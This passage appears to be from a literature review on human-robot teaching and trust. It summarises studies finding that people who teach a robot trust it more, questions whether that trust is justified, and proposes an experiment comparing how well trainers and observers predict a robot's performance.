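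Chi and Malle (2024), in *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*, randomly assigned people either to interactively teach or to supervise a virtual robot that was learning how to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. Over 15 trials, the robot went from making frequent mistakes to making almost none. The teachers' trust held up better than the supervisors' after the early mistakes, and they trusted the robot more on additional tasks. They also gave themselves more credit for its improvement than the supervisors did, even when it learned slowly.

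Because the researchers controlled the robot's performance, the teachers probably had less influence on it than they believed. The random assignment makes the study good evidence that teaching itself can raise trust, but it does not show that the extra trust was justified. Patience with early mistakes is useful if the robot later improves, but having taught it one set of tasks is weak evidence that it can do others.

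Tarakli also found that people felt more invested in a robot when they were more involved in teaching it. Whether they viewed it positively depended strongly on its behaviour and transparency. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) lists greater trust as a possible benefit of robots showing what they have learned. But a robot that shows it can't learn a task should lower its trainer's trust. This happened in Huang and colleagues' online study with the learner that couldn't use shape.

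No published experiment appears to have compared how accurately trainers and non-trainers judge the same physical robot. Researchers could have one person train a robot while another watches, ask both to predict how often it will succeed in situations neither has seen, and compare their predictions with the results. Trainers might predict better because they have paid closer attention to the robot's failures, or worse because they feel responsible for its success and may not realise how much they helped it by choosing easy situations.
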